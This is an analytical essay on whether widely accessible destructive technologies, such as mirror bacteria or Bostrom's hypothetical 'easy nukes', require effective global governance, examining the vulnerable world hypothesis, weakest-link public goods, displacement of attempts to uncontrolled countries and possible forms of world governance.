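# Does Widely Accessible Destructive Technology Require Effective Global Governance?

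## The claim and the ideas behind it

Widely accessible destructive technology is any technique that lets an individual or small group cause harm on a scale that would otherwise require the resources of a state. Writers on political philosophy and catastrophic risk disagree about whether a world of sovereign governments could contain such a technology. The difficulty is that if one country bans a dangerous technique and another does not, someone in the second may use it, out of malice or carelessness, and the harm may spread to the first.

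A current example from biology is mirror life, a hypothetical form of life whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of every known organism. *Mirror Life* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, warns that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, predators and most medicines, which work on molecules of the ordinary handedness, and spread through the biosphere. The rules on creating such bacteria differ from country to country. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, describes a United States government policy of July 2026 that prohibits seven categories of high-risk biological research, including the creation of mirror organisms. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's bioethics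 committee has recommended a global moratorium, but the recommendation is not binding. Even if the American ban works at home, it cannot protect Americans from a mirror bacterium that escapes from a laboratory in another country.

Nobody has yet made a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists who raised the alarm in December 2024 thought the capability was at least a decade away. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers doubt the wisdom of calling for moratoriums so early. The size of the danger is therefore in dispute, but it still illustrates the kind of danger the claim is about.

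### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest statement of the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but the worry is older. According to an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Bertrand Russell expressed an early version in a speech to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom defined the claim and classified the cases, and he began with a counterfactual history.

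In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard first tries secrecy, but few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the idea. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics brings the discovery within reach of any inventive student. Suppose he wins over Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot tell the public why, but the ban is itself a clue, and some of the dismissed physicists work out what secret could justify it. A few tell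 their colleagues in order to impress them. Somebody publishes the secret because he thinks the ban is wrong, and spies carry it abroad. Even in the unlikely event that nothing leaks from the United States, scientists in other countries, where the ban doesn't apply, make the discovery themselves.

Banning the ingredients would work no better. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might be willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time and some people would have hidden stores. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the ban is enforced through informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing the ingredients. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and the surviving knowledge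 of how to make them leaves any later society at risk.

Bostrom deliberately made the physics in this story as bad as possible: the ingredients are everywhere, no defence exists, and one person is enough. In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Treaties are part of the reason, but so is the difficulty of producing the material, which no government created. The thought experiment's problem with secrecy does have a real counterpart in mirror life. According to the summary of their strategy in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's researchers judge secrecy infeasible because the materials are available globally and laboratories in many countries have the skills.

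Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers whether a technique as bad as the one in the story could exist. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control. He argues that such recipes could exist even if none has arisen by chance, because chance explores only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand matter can search on purpose. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, whose inhabitants have never seen fire. Until they learn a good deal of chemistry, they have no reason to suspect that a strong spark and a little oxygen could set the landscape alight. Nielsen has made only rough checks of that chemistry. The example is not evidence that Earth has a recipe for ruin, but it makes it harder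 to be confident that Earth has none.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the idea that the urn contains at least one black ball. The precise version is conditional: if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features make up that condition:

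1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups on their territory to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems or protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
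3. Diverse motivations. A large population of people and states has the usual human spread of motives. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort to a substantial degree, and some would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the actors at the far end of that spread the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The chance that someone uses a destructive technology rises quickly with the number of people who have access to it. If each person with access has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance of at least one use is 63 per cent with a million people and more than 99 per cent with five million.

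Threats of punishment do little to deter people who accept the consequences. Bostrom suggests that even halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many willing users a new technology would need before it devastated civilization. The number could be one, or it could be in the hundreds. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the residual's new size and its old one.

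Bostrom defines "devastation" in the hypothesis as any disaster at least as bad as one that kills 15 per cent of all people alive, or one that cuts world GDP by more than half for over ten years. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold is similarly high, since world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

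He deliberately set the threshold well short of extinction, because he is interested in whether the consequences would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. A person who values living in a sovereign state, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The same reasoning could also support a lower threshold than his, since people might accept a great deal to prevent an attack that killed 5 per cent of humanity, which his threshold excludes.

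Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by what causes the devastation. In Type-1, as in his "easy nukes" example, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. In Type-2a, powerful actors have incentives to cause destruction, as when each of two nuclear powers could disarm the other by striking first and neither could trust the other to wait. In Type-2b, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons and the damage adds up, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In Type-0, well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology that carries a hidden risk, and bad luck leads to devastation. Widely accessible destruction is a Type-1 problem. The other types matter here only where they change the answer, for example where a government declines to suppress a technology because it hopes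 to use it as a weapon.

The more destructive a Type-1 technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a vulnerability. For example, a project might take five semi-skilled people a year. If it produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom is unsure whether the technology would count as a vulnerability. But if it produces a pathogen, and a single release anywhere would kill billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

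### Two gaps

Bostrom considers several remedies before turning to government. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, can delay a danger but cannot by itself deal with one that persists. Changing human motives would have to work on nearly everybody. Controls on materials help against some technologies, but not those whose ingredients are already everywhere. That leaves two weaknesses in the present order. Governments have weak control over individuals, and the world has weak control over governments. We can call these the policing gap and the interstate gap.

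Closing the policing gap completely would take measures that most people would find appalling. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feeds continuously, and officers investigate anything suspicious and can send police. If the price fell to around $140 per person per year, he estimates, covering everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He calls the device a "freedom tag", an Orwellian name meant to remind readers what else a government could do with it.

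Closing this gap alone would be enough to end some dangers. No government wants to lose its own cities, so if nuclear weapons were easy to make, many states might adopt heavy surveillance without outside pressure. If every state were willing and able to do this, and did, the danger would end without a new international body.

Other dangers do not call for stronger policing. Where a first strike is safe, the threat comes from governments themselves, and a state that watches its citizens perfectly is no less tempted to attack. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make matters worse. In the case of extreme global warming, emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards, so they don't need to intercept each act in advance. In both cases, the world lacks a way to get states to agree and to hold them to the agreement.

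If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, police would have to stop every attempt to release it. Every state would need police capable of this, including any state that refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy. Bostrom calls even one state's failure unacceptable in this case.

For widely accessible technology, the case for effective global governance rests on dangers like this pathogen. Such governance would reliably secure the cooperation of every state whose failure to cooperate would be catastrophic, including states with strong reasons to refuse. The vulnerable world hypothesis alone does not establish the need for it. The hypothesis could be true because of a first-strike weapon that no small group could build, or because of a Type-1 technology that every government would willingly suppress without being asked.

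### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. It is hard to imagine evidence that would settle the question because, as Nielsen points out, the hypothesis covers all the technologies that people might ever reach, and how destructive each one is depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire brigades and fire-resistant buildings. Nielsen also describes an opposite "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to arrive, and he allows for a continuum of positions between the two. He suspects that there are solutions other than the surveillance Bostrom describes, though he does not yet know which is the most promising.

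Bostrom claims to have found a "pro tanto reason" for stronger policing and stronger global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He does not recommend world government, all things considered. He says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He writes little about the difficulties and almost nothing about the possible harms because, he says, these are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer from this that he thinks the objections are weak.

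His reason is also narrow, because it supports only a capacity to solve the few coordination problems that would devastate civilization if left unsolved, not a body that manages trade or schooling. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), mention a world government, a dominant power and very robust cooperation between states as forms this capacity could take, but decline to choose among them.

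Bostrom doubts that the world can wait until a black ball comes into view before building the necessary institutions. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, whereas an international agreement can take decades. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Even so, he thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, such as tighter oversight of biotechnology, though these would cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a while.

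That leaves room for three positions. The first is that the world needs a global authority, an international body that can compel states without their consent on at least this one subject, because nothing weaker will bring in the last unwilling government. The second is that such an authority is too dangerous to create, because if it became a tyranny, no outside power could resist it and people would have no other country to flee to. The third is that looser arrangements are enough, namely treaties, pressure between governments, and norms among scientists. Current proposals on mirror life start with these looser arrangements. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommend an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. The RAND strategy, as Homeland Security Newswire summarizes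 it, calls for the United States to first seek collective restraint with the other scientific powers, especially China, on the view that a bloc of allies acting alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

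## Why one uncontrolled country might be enough

If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to install the surveillance and controls needed to prevent it. He compares a state that refuses because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the risk to everyone else would be far larger. He says other states would have grounds for complaint.

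Grounds for complaint are well short of grounds for compulsion, and Bostrom does not lay out every step between them. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. If the destructive act happens in one country, the harm reaches the others.
2. In an uncontrolled country, someone will sooner or later commit the act.
3. The other countries cannot shield themselves from the harm.
4. Unless somebody compels them, at least one country will stay uncontrolled.

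If all four premises are true, a world in which nobody can compel states ends in disaster, so compulsion is necessary. It may not be sufficient, since a state can obey an order to police its laboratories but do it badly. The premises also don't establish that a global authority must do the compelling, since a dominant power could do it instead. Each premise is also a matter of degree. "Sooner or later" could mean next year or within five centuries, and a premise that is nearly certain for one technology can be false for another.

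### Harm that crosses borders

The first premise is easiest to accept for anything that spreads by itself. SARS, which emerged naturally in China in 2002, is an example. The economist Scott Barrett recounts in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, so other countries lost the chance to prepare, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. The secrecy didn't break the international health regulations of the time, which required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

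Explosives are different because a bomb built in an uncontrolled country harms another country only if someone brings it over the border, where guards might find it. In the "easy nukes" story, the ingredients are everywhere, so an attacker can travel empty-handed and build the bomb in the target country. But if he succeeds, it is that country's own police who failed to stop him.

If an attacker stays at home, he and others like him ruin their own country. The death toll in Bostrom's definition of devastation is 15 per cent of the world's population, and only India and China hold more than that. Destroying any other single country would therefore fall short of that toll, unless a wider war or famine followed.

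### Someone who will cause it

Bostrom supports the second premise with a statistical argument that if enough people are able to act, someone almost certainly will. They don't have to cooperate or even know of one another. A first attack would also give other people the idea. Two organized groups, Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them.

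Someone with good intentions could also cause a disaster. Bostrom mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people share the same aims but judge the evidence differently. If any one of them can act alone, the person most optimistic about the risk in effect decides for everyone. A well-meaning biologist who thought the warnings about mirror bacteria were exaggerated could do as much damage by creating them as a terrorist could.

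These points apply to the whole world, but the premise is about one country. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, a country of five million people would contain about five members of the apocalyptic residual. If only one inhabitant in a thousand had the skill to use the technology, and skill were independent of motive, the expected number of people with both would be 0.005. A small uncontrolled country would probably go a long time without producing its own culprit if the technology were that hard to use, and the larger worry is that culprits could move there.

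Some people doubt that destruction is getting easier. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see anyone produce a data series that supports the common claim that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage, whether with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes Kevin Kelly, who wrote in 2012 that a person working alone today can't kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but lethality per dollar was about the same for nuclear weapons as for an AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

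Lethality per dollar is a sensible measure when attackers have to pay for their weapons, but it is less informative when they steal them or copy a published method that others spent a great deal to develop.

Hanson's doubt weakens the claim that the danger is visibly growing. It is a weaker objection to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns discoveries that nobody has made yet and that might arrive without any earlier trend. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who predicted as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and had long experience with the navy's weapons. Still, a flat record is some reason to think that the kind of technology the premise describes is not close.

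Many people expect the change to come in biology, partly because language models might teach novices to do what only trained scientists could do before. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

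Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The models did seem to help with individual steps, as those with access had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. People with models also did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent without), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A pooled analysis that the team added afterwards estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

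This is the best public evidence of its kind, but it settles little. So few people finished in either group that the study had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the nine people who succeeded did not show that they could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. Better models have appeared since, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

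The trial also doesn't test the premise, because it compared average novices with and without a tool. The premise concerns the rare person who is both able and willing. That person may be a trained biologist or belong to a group that includes one.

### Shields and antidotes

In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when it becomes reasonably affordable to stop the technology from causing unacceptable damage. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok builds on this, arguing that cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered improvements to the immune system might stop bioterrorism, as might strict surveillance of laboratories. He suggests countering easily made nuclear weapons with blast-resistant buildings, or with a population so spread out that no single explosion could kill many people. Wealth also helps, because richer societies can afford more protection.

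Tabarrok supposes that every black ball in the urn of inventions has its own white ball that neutralizes it. He thinks this almost certain because black balls are so rare. He estimates that there is at most about one for every 500 million white ones. He then imagines the smallest such urn, with one ball of each colour. A civilization that draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first, with no protection, whereas one that draws both together is never exposed. He concludes that having many people invent at once lowers the risk, and that faster invention lowers it further because each antidote arrives sooner.

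However, having many beneficial technologies (white balls) does not show that there is a defence against each destructive one, just as a large pharmacy may have nothing for a particular disease. Bostrom suggests that adequate protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. If so, they would leave the world permanently vulnerable once they became easy to make.

The point about speed is better, but it is only partly right. Suppose an antidote takes ten years to arrive and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent in each of those years. The chance of disaster before it arrives is then 40 per cent. Doing everything twice as fast would cut the wait to five years and the chance to 23 per cent. But research may take only half of the ten years, with the rest spent manufacturing the antidote and getting it to billions of people. Doubling the speed of research alone would then cut the wait to seven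 and a half years and the chance of disaster to 32 per cent. If somebody misuses the technology in the first month, neither kind of speed is likely to help.

Even so, the third premise is weaker than it looks, because how destructive a technology is depends partly on its surroundings. Nielsen notes that whether an organism can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. Governments can change such conditions, and they don't need other countries' consent to pay for outbreak monitoring or better air filters.

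Protection also does not have to be perfect. If it cut deaths per release from a billion to ten million, it would take 120 releases to reach Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion. This argument is harder to apply to mirror bacteria, because existing immune systems and most medicines might not work against them at all.

### Unable, unwilling and hostile states

Even if the first three premises hold, compulsion is necessary only if some country would otherwise stay uncontrolled. Countries could stay uncontrolled for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

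Some governments would like to control a dangerous technology but cannot. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) describes a similar problem in the campaign against smallpox. Some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on help from others, and the money was hard to raise even though the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs. According to the preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' volume, eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, in which the World Health Organization had no authority to intervene.

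Governments in this position need money, training and sometimes peace to police their laboratories. Ordering them to do it would achieve nothing unless whoever gave the order was also prepared to do the policing.

Other governments could impose controls but choose not to. They may value privacy, doubt the danger or profit from the industry. They could be compelled if anyone had the power to do it, but persuasion, payment or the threat of losing trade might also work. Bostrom's state with the constitutional right to privacy is one example, and it may be more open to a bargain than his comparison with a pirate haven implies. He asks for surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms" would prevent malicious use with almost perfect reliability. A free country could accept that goal and look for a less intrusive way to reach it, such as closely guarding a few critical materials instead of monitoring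 its citizens. Whether such a way exists depends on the technology.

A hostile government, meaning one that sponsors the destructive use or wants the technology as a weapon, is the hardest kind to win over by consent, so the fourth premise is most plausible in this case. Compulsion is also most dangerous against such a government, because it would require defeating the state or threatening it convincingly, and a government that already has the weapon can threaten back.

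Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods explains that a threatened punishment has to be severe enough that the offender would rather cooperate than suffer it, and credible, meaning that the countries imposing it are better off doing so than not. But severe punishments tend to hurt the countries that impose them, which makes them less credible. The risk that a pathogen released abroad will spread back to the country that released it may restrain a hostile government, unless that government believes it has a vaccine.

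### Weakest links

How many governments would be unwilling is partly a question about incentives, and economists have a theory that bears on it. It concerns public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good available to everyone is simply the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the contributions and X is the amount that everyone gets, three of the possible rules are:

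- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, … xₙ
- Best-shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂, … xₙ

Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods along similar lines and describes weakest-link goods as those that "depend on the states that contribute the least". Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives examples. Slowing climate change is close to a summation problem, since Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Diverting an asteroid is a best-shot problem that one capable country could solve for everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the disease survives as long as any country fails to eliminate it.

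The usual illustration of a weakest-link problem is a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along his own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. If all his neighbours build to two metres, a citizen who builds to one saves some labour, but he is flooded along with everyone else when the water rises above one metre. Building to three metres would waste labour. His best choice is to match the lowest of the others, provided that the protection is worth the work. Under the summation rule, someone who contributes nothing still benefits from what the others contribute, so free riding is much more tempting.

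For this reason, Hirshleifer finds that public goods are undersupplied considerably less under the weakest-link rule than under summation. The undersupply is worse under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act. He thinks the weakest-link rule explains why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games under all three rules, with one player choosing after another, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions.

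This is a problem for the fourth premise. One country's failure is so dangerous because the harm reaches every country, including the one that failed. If all governments feared the pathogen equally, a holdout would be hurting itself, so most would adopt controls without being compelled.

One reason not to rely too heavily on this is that people match low effort as well as high effort. On an island where people expect the lowest dike to be one metre high, nobody gains by building higher, so everyone can remain stuck at one metre. In later experiments with weakest-link games, many groups settled at low effort even when one member led by example. A government that expects some other country to leave its laboratories unguarded has less reason to pay for guarding its own.

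The other reason is that the theory assumes everyone wants the dike. A government that doubts the danger will build only as high as it thinks worthwhile, which limits everyone else's protection to that height. A hostile government may prefer to leave a gap. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods warns that a treaty may be inappropriate for weakest-link goods, because they require everyone to take part and joining a treaty is voluntary.

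Controlling a destructive technology is a weakest-link problem in the strict sense only if any uncontrolled country is almost certain to produce the disaster. Otherwise the risks add up. The expected number of catastrophes per year for the world is the sum of the expected numbers for each country, so a country that halves its own expected number makes everyone safer even if its neighbour does nothing.

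### How reliable 193 states would have to be

A simple calculation shows why many people still find the worry about a single state compelling. Suppose that each of the 193 UN member states has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a technology under control in any given year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all of them succeed in a given year is 0.999 to the power of 193, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one fails. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is about 85 per cent. To bring the yearly figure below 1 per cent, each state would have to be about 99.995 per cent reliable, which means failing roughly once in 19,000 years.

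However, the calculation is a weak argument for forcing states to adopt the controls, because the result would be the same even if all 193 had adopted them willingly. A global authority that made every state sign up but didn't improve their policing would face the same 18 per cent. To do better, it would have to make the policing more reliable, which wealthy countries could also do by paying for it.

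The assumption that all states are equally reliable is also artificial. If 183 states never failed and the other ten each had a 2 per cent chance of failing every year, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would again be about 18 per cent, and the obvious course would be to concentrate on those ten. Failures would not be fully independent either, since a worldwide depression might weaken many governments at once. If each state's reliability stayed the same, this correlation would make years with at least one failure rarer, but several states would fail together in those years. A lapse of control would lead to catastrophe only if someone exploited it or blundered before control was restored.

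### Displacement

Suppose that a technology without any controls would cause 0.5 catastrophes a year on average, or one every two years. Countries that account for 90 per cent of this risk then adopt controls that never fail. If nothing else changes, the expected number falls tenfold, to 0.05 a year, even though some countries remain uncontrolled.

But people can respond to controls by moving to an uncontrolled country. Suppose 30 per cent of the attempts that the controls would have stopped move there and succeed. The controls stop 0.45 catastrophes a year where they apply, and 30 per cent of that is 0.135, so the world total becomes 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. Extending the controls to 99.9 per cent of the original risk removes nearly all of the 0.05 but does little about the displaced attempts. The total is then 0.0005 + 0.30 × 0.4995, or about 0.15. The table gives the expected number of catastrophes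 a year for each combination of coverage and displacement, including an intermediate displacement rate.

| Share of the original risk under control | No displacement | 15 per cent displaced | 30 per cent displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.185 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.0005 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

On these assumptions, displacement matters more than coverage. Halving displacement lowers the total from 0.185 to 0.12, while extending coverage to nearly every remaining country lowers it only to 0.15.

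Displacement is the best support for the argument about a single state. If 30 per cent of blocked attempts always move to whatever haven is left, the total cannot fall below 0.15 until the last haven closes, when it drops to zero. Closing that last haven would therefore matter more than closing those of all the other latecomers together.

The displacement rate would probably not stay constant as the havens disappeared. If it did, then with 99.9 per cent of the original risk under control, about 300 displaced attempts would reach the remaining haven for every one that began there. An inflow of foreign specialists and equipment on that scale would be easy to notice, and other governments could restrict what their own citizens and companies sent there without the haven's consent. Displacement would be harder to limit for a technology that needs only published instructions and common materials.

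Controls can also change who uses a technology. Tabarrok's example is enriching uranium with lasers, a cheaper way to make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. If the United States or an international body banned it, he argues, companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for peaceful uses, would be the most likely to obey, and North Korea and Iran the least likely. A larger share of the remaining enrichment would then be dangerous, even though the total would fall.

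### How many people it takes

Both of these calculations leave out how many times a technology would have to be used to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks devastating civilization with "easy nukes" might take a separate attacker in each of several hundred cities. One uncontrolled country would then matter only in proportion to the number of attackers it could produce or take in. If a pathogen needs only a single release, one attacker is enough. Nobody knows in advance where a new technology would fall between these cases.

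A third illustration puts numbers on that ignorance. Suppose the number of ill-disposed people needed to cause devastation could be anything from 1 to 10,000,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That range contains seven tenfold steps, each equally likely to include the true number. Halving the number of ill-disposed people in the world covers 0.30 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it reduces the risk by 0.30 ÷ 7, or about 4 percentage points. Cutting their number to a tenth covers a whole step and reduces the risk by about 14 points.

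Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the existing risk by 5 or 10 per cent, which is consistent with the fall of 4 percentage points in this illustration. The chance that the residual contains enough people is 56 per cent if it contains 8,000 and a little over 51 per cent if it contains 4,000, so halving it removes about 8 per cent of the original risk. Bostrom's scale is also shorter, since he starts from a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people. He treats it as about equally likely that the number would be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

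Suppose that controls worked perfectly everywhere except in one country with 1 per cent of the world's population, and that nobody moved there. That country would contain 80 of the 8,000 dangerous people. On the same scale, if all 80 had the technology and used it, the chance of devastation would be 27 per cent, compared with 56 per cent if all 8,000 did. Stopping 99 per cent of the dangerous people would therefore remove only about half of the risk. The remaining risk comes from technologies so destructive that 80 or fewer users would be enough. If devastation took several hundred users, the country would have too few, and controls elsewhere would suffice.

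The case for compulsion is therefore strongest in the most extreme scenarios, where one person or a handful could cause the destruction, but these are also the scenarios with the least evidence. Hanson is wary of basing policy on them, citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". He worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives policymakers' past response to speculation about nanotechnology as an example. Some unlikely but extreme scenarios also count against stronger governance, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against those that support it.

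## What would count as effective global governance

"Effective global governance" can mean a result, in which every state whose failure would be catastrophic reliably cooperates, however that comes about. It can also mean an institution that makes states cooperate when they would rather not. If a single uncontrolled country would be fatal, the world needs the result almost by definition. It may not need the institution, because treaties that every government kept would produce the same result.

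Bostrom's wording falls between the two. He asks for a capacity to secure cooperation "even where there are very strong incentives to defect" from an agreement or to refuse to sign it. A world whose governments all happened to agree this year would lack that capacity, since a coup in one of them could end the agreement. But he doesn't claim that only a body that can compel states could provide it.

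Effective global governance would only have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development and use of possible black-ball technologies, and stop the worst damage to shared resources. Bostrom doesn't require its means to be legitimate, so in theory a superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on everyone in an emergency would qualify. Dealing with widely accessible destructive technology alone would require even less. Every government would have to stop people on its territory from using the technology, and someone would have to help the governments that can't.

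### A scale of forms

Proposals for global governance differ in how many subjects the common body covers, whether it can bind holdouts, who controls armed force, and whether the body is formed by consent or conquest. The table compares five forms on these features.

| Form | Subjects | Power over a holdout | Armed force | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspection | Usually one | Only the pressure that other states choose to apply | Stays with each state | Consent |
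| Single-subject authority | One | Binding orders on that subject | Usually stays with states, which have to enforce the orders | Consent, or pressure from strong states |
| World federation | Those listed in its constitution | Binding law for every member state and its citizens | Federal government holds at least the heaviest weapons | Usually consent |
| World state | Potentially all | Binding law for everyone | World state holds a monopoly | Consent or conquest |
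| Singleton | At least those that affect its own survival | Nobody can successfully defy it on a vital matter | No rival can threaten it, whether or not it has an army | Any |

The largest step for this argument is from a treaty to an authority, but the difference between them is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A treaty can formally forbid members to withdraw and set penalties for those that do, but it can't lawfully bind a state that never joined. An authority founded entirely by consent would therefore have no legal power over the last country to refuse. Somebody would have to coerce that country, and an authority without its own forces would have to ask its members to do it.

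At the far end of the scale, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if it tells people to favour others who follow it and spreads until everyone finds it in their interest to comply. A singleton could leave its inhabitants as free to pursue their own goals as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually.

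A singleton would solve the problem of small groups, but largely because of how Bostrom defines it. A world government that a handful of people could destroy would not be a singleton, because it could not prevent every threat to its existence. The definition therefore assumes the policing that global governance is supposed to provide. The moral code illustrates the problem, since it works by rewarding people who cooperate, and such rewards would not sway the apocalyptic residual.

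### What it would demand inside each country

A body that could bind every state would still have to decide what to require. In the hardest case, where anyone can make the weapon from common materials, it might require states to build Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would classify each wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If it flagged something and an officer was still suspicious after reviewing it, the officer could ask the wearer for an explanation before sending anyone. People could remove the tag only in places with enough fixed sensors, such as most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide names and faces until an investigation needed them.

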